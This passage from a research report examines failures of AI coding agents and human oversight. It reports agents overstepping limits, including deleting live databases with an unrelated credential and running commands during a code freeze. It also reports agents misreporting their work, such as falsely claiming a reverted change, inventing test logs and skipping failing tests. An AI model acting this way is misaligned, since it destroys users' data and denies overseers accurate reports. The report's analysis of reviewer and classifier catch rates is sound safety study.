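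These measures also have drawbacks. The shop owes about $120,000 in refunds after a busy sale weekend, but the daily limit allows only $40,000 over the two days, so two thirds of the customers would have to wait. A manager could inspect a sample of the refunds and raise the limit for that weekend, making one decision instead of approving 4,000 refunds individually. A hold can also be too short. A 24-hour hold on Saturday's refunds would expire on Sunday, before anyone returned to the office.

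The repayment procedure hardly changes the total, partly because u counts only the shop's costs. It could still spare a customer an overdraft.

### What recovery cannot undo

Some harm, such as the disclosure of an illness or an injury from the wrong drug, cannot be rolled back. Customers whose money goes missing for three days may shop elsewhere even after they get it back. For such harm, r is close to zero, so snapshots and compensating actions do almost nothing, and the company has to lower p or D before the agent acts. Withholding access is often the best way to do this. For example, an agent that answers questions about deliveries doesn't need to read notes about a customer's health.

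Backups can also fail together with the system they protect. If one credential can delete both a database and its backups, a single mistake can destroy both. An error can also go unnoticed for longer than backups are kept. If an agent has been entering wrong allergy records for three weeks and the clinic keeps backups for two, every backup contains some of the errors. The clinic needs older copies, stored where the agent has no access, and it has to practise restoring them.

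An automated checker may also make the same mistakes as the agent it reviews. Claude Code's classifier and the agent are usually both Claude models, so they may misread a situation in the same way. Withholding the agent's explanations from the classifier removes only one source of shared error.

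## The case that coding agents already operate live systems

Many coding agents run commands that can reach live databases and cloud accounts. Coding agents seem safe because a programmer can read a proposed change before anyone uses it, but running commands goes beyond proposing changes. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) describe this as a shift from suggestion to execution and consider it the main source of the failures they study.

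People who take this view want requirements to depend on each action and its setting, whether or not the vendor calls its product an assistant. The table shows how that could work for a coding agent at the online shop.

| What the agent does | Setting | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a database | A disposable copy in a sandbox | None |
| Deletes a database | The live system, where the hosting company keeps deleted data for 48 hours | An immediate alert to someone who can undo the deletion |
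| Deletes a database | The live system, where deletion is immediate and permanent | No access, or a person's approval each time |
| Rewords a help page | Code that a reviewer reads before release | Ordinary review |
| Changes the program that checks the backups | Code that a reviewer reads before release | Ordinary review, and a trial restoration from a backup |

### How a test task deleted a live database

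In July 2025, an agent from the software-building platform Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the live system. Al Hasan and Biswas mention that it had run unauthorised commands. The agent's credentials evidently still allowed changes, so the freeze was an instruction that the system did not enforce.

A case from April 2026 is better documented because both companies involved published accounts. PocketOS sells software that car rental businesses use for bookings, payments and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the company was using the coding tool Cursor with the model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage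 volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

The agent needed a token, a kind of credential, to do this and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it also allowed deletions. The agent sent Railway a single request, which deleted the live database within nine seconds.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. A model's explanation of its own earlier behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it, but such a guess fits the other facts. The agent was also working under written safety rules. The one Crane quotes forbids destructive commands in Git, a version control system, unless the user asks for them. Read literally, it doesn't cover storage volumes.

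Abdelwahab's statement for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that customers who deleted a volume from the company's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the same deletion through the API, the interface that programs use, took effect at once. Crane had alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have left plenty of time to undo the deletion. Railway has since added one to the API.

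Crane at first believed that the backups were gone too, and restored a three-month-old copy. But Railway kept separate offsite disaster backups and had recovered the data by 27 April, according to a message from Crane in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. The data was still missing on the Saturday after the deletion, when drivers arrived to collect cars and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. Crane spent that day helping the businesses rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

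The two companies disagree about the token. Crane says that every Railway token gives full access, while Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed but the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Some press reports conflict with both accounts. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that the agent found a key for AWS, Amazon's cloud service. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that PocketOS used the agent on live infrastructure rather than in a test environment. That version would suggest that companies can solve the problem by giving agents only test tasks. According to Crane, PocketOS had done so, and the token let the agent reach live systems anyway.

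People can make the same mistake. Eleven days earlier, another Railway customer trying to fix a database that would not start sent the same deletion request for the wrong volume, according to the customer's forum post, *PostgresSQL Volume lost*. In another thread, *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee replied that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent. This supports putting the safeguard on the action, where it protects against mistakes by hurried engineers as well as agents. Abdelwahab thinks agents still add to the danger because they work faster and can drift from their instructions.

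A safeguard on one action may not cover another with the same effect. Another Railway customer lost live data to a database command that left the storage volume in place. A reply in the thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* calls this a very different scenario, because Railway's safeguards concern the deletion of whole volumes. A company that sets requirements for each action separately would have to identify every action that could cause the same loss.

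### How a cleanup script left its test folder

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 working files in 103 seconds. This is one person's account, and the developer has since deleted the post, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*.

InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) gives the most detail. The developer was repairing software that analyses historical data on stock options. Claude Code had to copy the files it needed, fix and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. The first ten repair tasks went well. The eleventh involved rebuilding a test folder that contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that point to another location, in this case the developer's live files.

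The agent cleared the test folder with a script it had written, according to the French report *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*. The script treated the junctions as ordinary folders and deleted everything they pointed to. About 55,550 files disappeared, but the task required deleting only about 7,300 of them.

The agent needed only the ability to run commands on the developer's own computer to do this, not a cloud credential. The work looked assistive because it took place in a test folder and Git kept earlier versions of the files. But the folder linked to the originals, and the deletion also destroyed Git's stored contents. Git could still list thousands of file names but couldn't restore the files. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that other developers criticised the lack of a remote backup.

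A copy on another machine would have made the loss recoverable. A sandbox that blocked changes to the original files, even through a junction, would have prevented it. An approval gate might not have helped, because a reviewer would have had little reason to refuse a request to clear a test folder.

Confusing a test system with a live one seems to be a recurring mistake. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Claude Opus 5 mixed up the two in July 2026 and destroyed a database. Backups restored only part of the data.

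### What 547 incident reports show

Al Hasan and Biswas searched systematically for such failures in 16,586 issues (problem reports from users) on the GitHub pages of 13 coding models and tools. Three language models voted on which issues were relevant, leaving 789. Three people then read those and confirmed 547 safety failures, all of which happened in ordinary use, without an attacker.

The table lists the most common categories. One incident can belong to several.

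| Category | What happened | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint or instruction violation | The agent did something the user had ruled out, or ignored a direct request | 221 | 40% |
| Destructive operation | It permanently deleted data, code or system files without authorisation | 134 | 24% |
| Authorisation bypass | It got around access controls or left its permitted area | 100 | 18% |
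| Contextual forgetting | It lost track of the state of the work or of earlier constraints | 89 | 16% |
| Deception | It claimed to have done something without evidence that it had | 86 | 16% |
| Fabrication | It produced false evidence, such as an invented test log | 53 | 10% |

"Deception" here describes the agent's output and implies nothing about intent. A reviewer who relies on a deceptive report may approve work that the agent never did. In one incident, a user told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add code to a live web service without modifying anything already there. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. The agent then falsely told the user that it had reversed the change.

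Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of the incidents (60%) as high or critical in severity. Data loss occurred in 170 and security breaches in 101. More than 65% arose while agents were fixing bugs or setting up and configuring systems, tasks that often require changes to a running environment. None of the 185 earlier papers on code-model safety that they reviewed covered destructive operations or authorisation bypass.

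The "critical" category includes the loss of 3,000 lines of working code and $2,400 in wasted cloud fees, which are painful but far from catastrophic. The selection process also raises the share of severe cases, because the reviewers removed ordinary bugs with no operational effect and few users report trivial ones.

A collection of failures also doesn't count the sessions in which nothing went wrong, so it can't give a failure rate. The 547 incidents would mean about one such failure per 1,800 sessions if they came from a million sessions, or one per 1.8 million if they came from a billion. The collection can't show that fixing bugs is riskier than other work either, since people may use agents for it more often. Some failures are missing because nobody noticed or reported them. Incident reports can show that a kind of failure happens in real use, and sometimes which safeguards failed to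 stop it.

### What nearly a million tool calls show

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy examined how agents are used rather than how they fail. Of the 998,481 tool calls it analyzed, 0.8% were irreversible, 73% had some human involvement, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Based on these figures, the PocketOS failure looks like a rare exception.

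Even a small share of irreversible calls can affect many tasks. If a task takes 100 calls and each is equally likely to be irreversible, about 55% of tasks contain at least one irreversible call. These calls probably cluster in certain jobs, which would make the true share lower. The headline figures don't show how many irreversible calls came from coding agents.

The labels also don't separate actions on live systems from evaluations. Anthropic had Claude classify each call in context, including the conversation history, but a classifier could still get a call wrong if the conversation left out a fact about the system. The PocketOS request didn't reveal Railway's deletion rules, which made the deletion permanent through one interface and reversible for 48 hours through another. In the September case, a command to run a cleanup script on a test folder would probably have looked harmless if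 nothing in the conversation mentioned where the junctions pointed.

The 73% figure is probably too high. Anthropic checked Claude's labels by hand and found that its "no human involvement" labels were almost always right, but that it sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none. On the other hand, the figure may miss reviews that customers do later, where Anthropic can't see them. The sample also gives extra weight to agents that make many calls, such as coding agents that edit files repeatedly, and it covers only one provider's models in late 2025 and early 2026. Above all, the study didn't record which calls caused harm, so it can't be combined with the GitHub incidents to calculate a failure rate.

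The study is more informative about supervision. Experienced users move from approving actions to monitoring them. The pattern is similar on Anthropic's wider service, where people were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, perhaps because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Claude Code also stops by itself to ask for clarification, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though the study cannot show whether it stopped at the right moments.

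Anthropic concludes that rules should not require approval of every action, and should focus on whether people can intervene. That works when an error develops slowly, such as when an agent spends 20 minutes rewriting the wrong part of a program, but not when a deletion takes nine seconds or a script removes 540 files a second. Even an attentive user could not have stopped the PocketOS request once the agent had sent it. The study's own evidence therefore fits oversight that depends on the action, where people monitor ordinary edits and stricter controls apply to fast and permanent changes.

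### When reviewed code is expensive

Code that a person has reviewed can also do great harm, because after release it runs without anyone approving each result. In the earlier example, a faulty code change cost the online shop 20 dollars, assuming someone found the fault before release. But if 2% of changes to the refund code are faulty, tests and review catch 95% of the faults, and each missed fault causes the shop to overpay customers by 240,000 dollars over a sale weekend, the expected loss is 0.02 × 0.05 × 240,000 = 240 dollars per change. The extra 2-dollar check, which was not worth adding before, would prevent 192 dollars of expected loss per change if it caught 80% of the remaining faults.

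An agent can run up charges that go unnoticed for months. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a developer who asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a small development dataset. The agent chose a database meant for large companies, at 375 dollars a month, and gave no warning. Six months later the developer received a bill for 2,400 dollars, for something that should have cost about 30 dollars.

Outages caused by AI code also seem to be common. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, describes a report suggesting that four in five organisations have had them. A company with one short outage counts the same as a company with ten long ones, so the figure is little help in estimating how often changes fail or how much damage they do.

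The most troubling faults are in the systems people rely on for recovery. In *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, Ferris and Bonilla (2026) followed a platform that a healthcare practice uses for work such as scheduling and payroll. Coding agents wrote the software, and the platform's operator had no formal training in software engineering. The agents were assistive by design. The operator approved each plan, a separate agent reviewed the code, and she tested the result in staging before deciding whether to release it.

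This worked well for things she could see, such as whether a page behaved as she intended. The clearest failures were in things she could not inspect directly:

- Several backup monitors checked that intermediate steps had happened, but not that a usable backup existed.
- An audit stopped running without reporting a failure.
- A report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned results. If five of 20 checks never ran and the other 15 passed, such a report would show 100%.
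- A monitor mistook legitimate long-running work for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's operations.

In the last case, assistive agents had helped build something that acted on a live system without approval. The backup monitors could have done even more damage, because they affect how much every other error costs. Suppose a company believes it can restore its database for $500 after 95% of accidents, and that the other 5% would cost $200,000 each. It expects to lose an average of $10,475 per accident. If the backups are unusable, the average loss is actually $200,000, about 19 times as high, and the company may learn this only when it tries to restore the database.

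To address this, the operator deliberately recreated a failure and confirmed that the relevant test detected it. Ferris and Bonilla also conclude from the faulty repairs that no check should have enough authority for one wrong result to trigger harmful action. Their study covers one operator and one platform, and they compared her account with project records where they could. It can't show how common such faults are or whether human programmers would have made fewer, but it does show that a reviewer can approve every change without knowing whether the safeguards work.

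### What the division can still describe

Supporters of the division between assistive and operational agents can accept all this and apply the terms to deployments instead of products. A deployment is an agent together with its tools, its credentials and the people who supervise it. Al Hasan and Biswas cite Cursor as a tool whose output a developer reviews before it reaches the codebase. That is true of many teams that use it, but at PocketOS the agent deleted a database before anyone could review the request, so that deployment was operational.

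Some requirements also apply to the whole deployment rather than to any single action. Someone has to be on duty when the agent runs at the weekend, know how to stop it, and be able to restore the data. A rule for individual refunds will not ensure this, and it will not reveal that 4,000 acceptable-looking refunds share one mistake. Rules for actions also depend on someone classifying each action correctly, and the September deletion began with an action that looked safe.

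This reply is weak because a deployment can change while the agent is working. PocketOS would reasonably have called its agent assistive that Friday, until the agent found the token. A company therefore has to classify a deployment by everything the agent could reach, including credentials in files unrelated to its task, and test what each credential permits. By this standard, a coding assistant on an ordinary laptop may well be operational, because developers often keep tokens and saved passwords there.

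A company that wants the lighter requirements for assistive agents can remove that access. According to Ferris and Bonilla, for example, the healthcare operator's coding agents could reach the code, test data and staging, but the system's design and file permissions blocked them from the practice's live data.

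## Do human reviewers catch dangerous actions?

Companies assume that a person will notice a bad action, whether they trust an assistive agent or require approval before an operational one acts. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate the agent's work. In the refund example, the better reviewer caught 80% of wrong batches and the worse one caught 14%. The lower figure is close to what Anthropic measured in August 2026.

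### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to code in an environment set up for the study and answer permission prompts. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

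The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which a separate model checks risky commands before they run, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The table shows how the two sets of decisions overlapped.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers would have added little even as a second check. They stopped only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, compared with about 16 expected from their overall rate, so they tended to miss the same commands as the model. Using both checks would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

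Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. At the 5% rate, the shop's 50-dollar check on a refund batch barely covers its cost. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, since people who approve everything quickly may be more likely to reach 50 prompts.

With a sample this large, chance could have shifted the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. The setting is a bigger concern. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and a developer might look harder at a command aimed at her own live database. But the commands were clearly dangerous, which may have made them easier to catch, and people often try harder when they know someone is evaluating them.

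Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the human reviewers or auto mode blocked in this experiment, and a check that blocked everything would catch 100% of the dangerous ones. Auto mode is probably not that strict, since it blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in Anthropic's earlier test on its own staff's work. The experiment is good evidence about people clicking through routine prompts, but it didn't test a specialist examining one important change. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

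### What users approve in their own work

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts and reject 39% of plans, but these rates don't show how often users catch dangerous actions, because nobody knows how many of the prompts or plans were dangerous. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, 10,000 prompts would include ten dangerous ones, and the 300 that users refused could include all ten or none. Users also reject plans because they would prefer a different design, so the 39% shows that they engage with plans, but not that they spot the harmful ones.

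Many users let the agent run commands without asking them. As of June 2026, 5% of active command-line users had a rule that let the agent run any shell command, and another 43% had rules that Anthropic considers nearly equivalent, such as permission to run any Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off. If dangerous commands were equally common in all sessions, and users caught 13.6% of those they saw, these sessions alone would reduce the overall catch rate to about 10%.

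*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that problems with user review played a part in 105 of 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80 of the 105, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. Reports of harm can't show how often prompts prevented it.

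Anthropic also compared harm in real sessions from May and June 2026, using sessions that its safety system had flagged from accounts that had opted in to this use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode.

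These users chose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work, and those who chose auto mode may have set longer tasks. Flagging alone could also produce a gap. Suppose that 63 sessions in each mode caused serious harm, and that the safety system flagged 1,000 manual sessions but 2,625 in auto mode. The harmful share of flagged sessions would be 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode, even though both modes did equal harm. The comparison gives no sign that manual approval prevents more harm, but it can't establish how much safer auto mode is.

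### Why people stop checking reliable machines

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. It cited experiments that found even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Operators also monitor a machine poorly once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Some employers made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are". A tired reviewer could be just as inattentive when filling in the written justifications that IMDA suggests for high-risk approvals.

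Companies often automate a decision because a computer makes it faster or better than a person, and then ask a person to check the computer. The reviewer can't follow every step in real time, so they can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Her point is weaker for refunds, which a clerk can compare with the price of the returned item, than for a database command that the reviewer could not have written.

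*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) summarises later research on the related problems of automation complacency, in which people monitor a reliable system less, and automation bias, in which they accept its recommendation instead of looking for their own evidence. Complacency could explain why Anthropic's testers got worse as their sessions went on, while someone who reads a request carefully and still believes the agent's account of it could be showing automation bias. Breaks and shorter shifts may reduce complacency, but a rested reviewer still needs an independent source, such as the shop's price records, to find out that the agent is wrong.

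### How developers review an agent's work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, for about an hour each, in July and August 2025. All used agents for work at least weekly, and 13 had programmed for seven years or more. Twelve worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, because developers elsewhere were often reluctant to discuss confidential work. The researchers asked the developers what they did before, during and after an agent's work, and grouped the answers by theme.

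The developers put much of their effort into preparation. They set limits on the agent, planned the work with it and divided large jobs into small tasks. They rarely watched it run. When they reviewed the results afterwards, they used four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's explanations or its summary of changes for anything odd.
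- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject, such as an unfamiliar programming language.

One developer, however, read and approved every line, because colleagues made decisions that relied on his knowing how the code worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary because agents produce more output than anyone can read. Their interviews show that skilled people use these shortcuts, but not how many errors get through as a result. The participants were also heavy users who mostly gave agents small tasks, so the findings may not apply to long-running work.

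Users have already reported cases where some of the shortcuts fail. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) collected 163,487 Reddit posts about agents from January 2025 to June 2026. The researchers sorted failures into 23 types and used a language model to identify 6,623 failures in 4,367 of the posts. In 11.5% of these failures, the agent departed from the approved or expected plan, and in 10.3% it misreported what it had done. One user asked an agent to make failing tests pass, and it marked them to be skipped. The posts show that a plan or a passing test can mislead a reviewer, but the percentages don't measure how often agents fail, since people choose what to post.

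Dissanayake and colleagues measured how often reviewers miss such problems. Thirty-six people who knew Python each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a hidden defect in the other two. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5. They went beyond the required check in 65 of the 71 cases, but many of their checks could not have revealed the defect. In a billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily show this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance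 should then be zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the defect but misread it.

Programming skill helped participants fix hidden defects, but experience with agents made no measurable difference. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so this is weak evidence, but it fits Bainbridge's view that people relax when a machine seems to be working. She recommended that automatic systems "should fail obviously".

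### When the costliest errors are the hardest to notice

Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced agent users. Each read scenarios for five types of failure and rated how serious each type was and how easy it would be to notice. Participants tended to rate more serious types as harder to notice (rank correlation −0.61). Examples included agents that got around security controls, took consequential actions without asking, or misreported what they had done.

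These ratings are opinions, and nobody tested whether participants would notice the failures. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than people who hadn't, so unfamiliarity may account for part of the correlation. Participants also can't report failures they didn't notice.

If the pattern is real, an average catch rate overstates how much loss reviewers prevent. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors. Ninety of them cost 100 dollars each, and a reviewer catches 80% of these. The other ten cost 10,000 dollars each, and she catches 20%. She catches 74% of the errors but prevents only 25% of the loss, or 27,200 of 109,000 dollars. The earlier formula, p·c·L, works only if c is the same for cheap and expensive errors. A company should therefore measure the catch rate for its most expensive errors separately.

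### Many small approvals or a few substantial ones

A small approval covers one step and takes a few seconds. A substantial one covers a whole plan, batch or release, and gives the reviewer time and evidence to judge it. The shop could ask a clerk to approve 4,000 separate refunds or 20 batches. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that batches are better, but the two approaches differ in the number, content and timing of reviews, and each difference could matter.

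*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested designs with different numbers of prompts. In it, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the user's request, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

| Who decided | Average number of prompts | Overreach blocked |
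|---|---|---|
| The participant, for every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| An AI model for eight actions, the participant for the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Rules the participant had set in advance, with prompts where a rule was "ask" | 10.9 | 39.6% |

Fewer prompts did not lead to better decisions. People in the second group spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with about eight in the first, but blocked no more overreach. In the third group, most of the rules participants chose were "ask", and they then approved two thirds of the overreach those rules sent back to them. But the whole study took about 11 minutes, hardly long enough for fatigue to set in, so it can't show how people would do after a full day of prompts, when reducing the number should help most.

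Better information seems to help more. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's restrictions. In one scenario, the user lets an auditor receive only summary totals, and the agent asks to send the auditor a file made from the raw invoices. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer has to know where the data came from to catch the violation. Four groups of 20 saw different prompts.

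| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests refused | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 57% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a full history | 68% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 76% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts, and the further gain from rearranging them could be due to chance. Reviewers in the last two groups still approved seven of 30 unsafe requests in which the harm depended on links between several steps. The extra information is worth the added review time when errors are expensive. If it raised the catch rate on the shop's refund batches from 45% to 76%, it would prevent about $310 of expected loss per batch, and each review would take 17 seconds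 longer.

A clearer display can also make people overconfident. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that uses a web browser. Their final design helped participants find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve accuracy, and participants who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

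The best time for a review depends on whether people can redo the work. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people supervise agents, with checks either during a task or only at the end. Checks during the task reduced completion time by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred them. An early check can catch a mistake before it affects later steps. These time savings apply to work that people can repeat, not to irreversible actions, and the study doesn't show that reviewers miss fewer errors when they check earlier.

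Catch rates in these studies range from 13.6% for single commands to 76% for the best-informed reviewers. The design of the review may explain some of this difference, but so may how often participants saw unsafe actions. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were unsafe, and 39% of the actions in Yan's were overreach, so participants had good reason to expect problems. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command per session, which is usually closer to what reviewers face in practice.

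The evidence is strong enough to reject routine approval as the main protection against dangerous commands. It gives some support to holding fewer reviews with better information, but mostly to the better information. Even a 76% catch rate would fall short of the 90% the shop would need to keep severe losses within a 0.1% ceiling.

### How to test expert reviewers

Randomised tests on live work would settle much of this. The reviewers should be experts in the system, such as engineers who run a database or pharmacists who check prescriptions. Researchers would randomly assign them to approve single actions or whole batches, during the work or at the end, and with a short description or independent evidence. Varying these three conditions separately would show which one made the difference. Irreversible actions would need approval beforehand in every group.

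Researchers would measure catch rates by planting harmful requests, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest employers do. They would also record how many good requests each group refused, how long the reviews took and how much harm each missed error would have done. Reliably telling a 60% catch rate from a 75% one would require about 150 planted requests per group, each sent to a different reviewer. If one request in 50 is planted, each group would need 7,500 requests in total. A large company could collect these quickly, but a shop with one batch a day would need about 20 years.

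Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a machine's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the machine. Employers should therefore tell reviewers that some requests contain planted errors, but not which ones. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones, so specialists should audit a sample of approved requests for real errors.

The tests should also compare an automated check alone with the same check plus an expert. Anthropic's testers stopped only 5% of the dangerous commands that auto mode let through. An engineer who knows that a "test" folder links to live files might catch many more, because she has information that the check lacks.

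## Do agents hold back from costly and irreversible actions?

Since reviewers miss many dangerous commands, companies might hope that an agent will stop itself. An agent's caution acts as another check that, like human review, can miss dangerous commands. An agent that stops too readily also leaves harmless work undone. Caution would be most useful if it increased with the possible harm.

### Acting on vague instructions

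Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested this with UnderSpecBench, a set of 69 kinds of task in releasing and running software, such as deleting old branches of code or restarting a service. Each is based on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behaviour. They wrote 32 versions of each instruction, or 2,208 in total, by varying three things:

- how clearly it stated the action (four levels);
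- how precisely it identified the target (four levels, from a unique name to a phrase like "the old one");
- whether it described a contained system or a shared live one, where a mistake would spread and nobody could undo it (two levels).

The files, the tools and the correct action stayed the same. Five combinations of coding agent and model carried out the instructions in isolated containers, without approval prompts. Software compared the system's state before and after each run. A run counted as a safe success only if the agent performed the intended action on the right target and did no more than necessary.

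| What varied | Runs in which the agent acted | Safe successes among those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Action, from clearest to vaguest | 72.3% to 58.5% | 50.9% to 29.4% |
| Target, from clearest to vaguest | 70.9% to 59.5% | 67.9% to 8.6% |
| Blast radius, from narrow to wide | 65.5% to 64.0% | 42.4% to 43.0% |

Agents acted only slightly less often when the instruction described a wide blast radius. Vague targets led to far more errors than vague actions, because agents guessed which object the user meant. When agents acted, they changed a wrong object in 9.6% of runs with the clearest targets and 75.1% with the vaguest. With the two columns combined, agents overstepped in about 23% of all runs with the clearest targets and 54% with the vaguest.

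The test's design may partly explain why the agents' behavior changed little with blast radius. Only the wording differed between versions, so an agent that inspected the container would have found the same system in both. The user also asked for the action in both versions, and an agent should restart a named live service when someone clearly asks it to. A wide blast radius matters more when the agent is unsure of the target, because a wrong guess then does more damage. The pooled rates combine cases where the request was clear with cases where the target was uncertain.

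How often agents exceeded the necessary scope varied widely by kind of system. In seven kinds, where the action changes one bounded object such as a ticket or a build file, they did so in 14.4% to 37.6% of runs. The rate was 59.8% for deployment and traffic controls, and 77.2% for infrastructure and monitoring. Services share these controls, so an edit to a routing rule meant for one service can redirect traffic for others. Each kind of system had at most eight kinds of task, so the individual percentages are rough.

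Ji and colleagues found that, among runs in which the agent acted, 55.8% to 67.8% broke at least one boundary, depending on the configuration. Across all runs, the range was 27.0% to 46.3%. DeepSeek-V4 had both the most safe successes and the most violations, because it acted in 83% of runs and asked the user a question in only 1.7%. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 44.5% of runs in Claude Code. The surrounding software also affected how often a model asked. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex but only 10.5% in OpenCode, another coding agent. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes it easier for the model to ask the user questions.

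### Judging an action and taking it

Pochampally (2026) found a much stronger response to irreversibility in *DelegationBench*, a benchmark of 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and a proposed action. In one, the user asks an agent to clean up generated files, and the agent proposes either to move a thumbnail to the Trash, which keeps it for 30 days, or to delete it permanently. Ten models judged each scenario five times, choosing whether to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse.

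The benchmark includes 48 pairs of scenarios designed to differ in one feature. Making the action irreversible lowered the share of "act" choices by 16.7 to 63.3 percentage points, depending on the model. Raising the stakes lowered it by 0 to 65 points. Removing the user's request for the action had the largest effect, lowering the share by 78.3 to 100 points.

Pochampally then gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks, with simulated tools and a way to ask the user questions. Every model asked for permission less often when acting on the scenarios than when judging them.

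| Model | Fall in "act" choices when irreversible (points) | Asked when judging | Asked when acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.3 | 24.6% | 14.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.3 | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60.0 | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.7 | 19.2% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 45.0 | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 36.7 | 40.0% | 6.7% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 26.7 | 23.4% | 5.7% |
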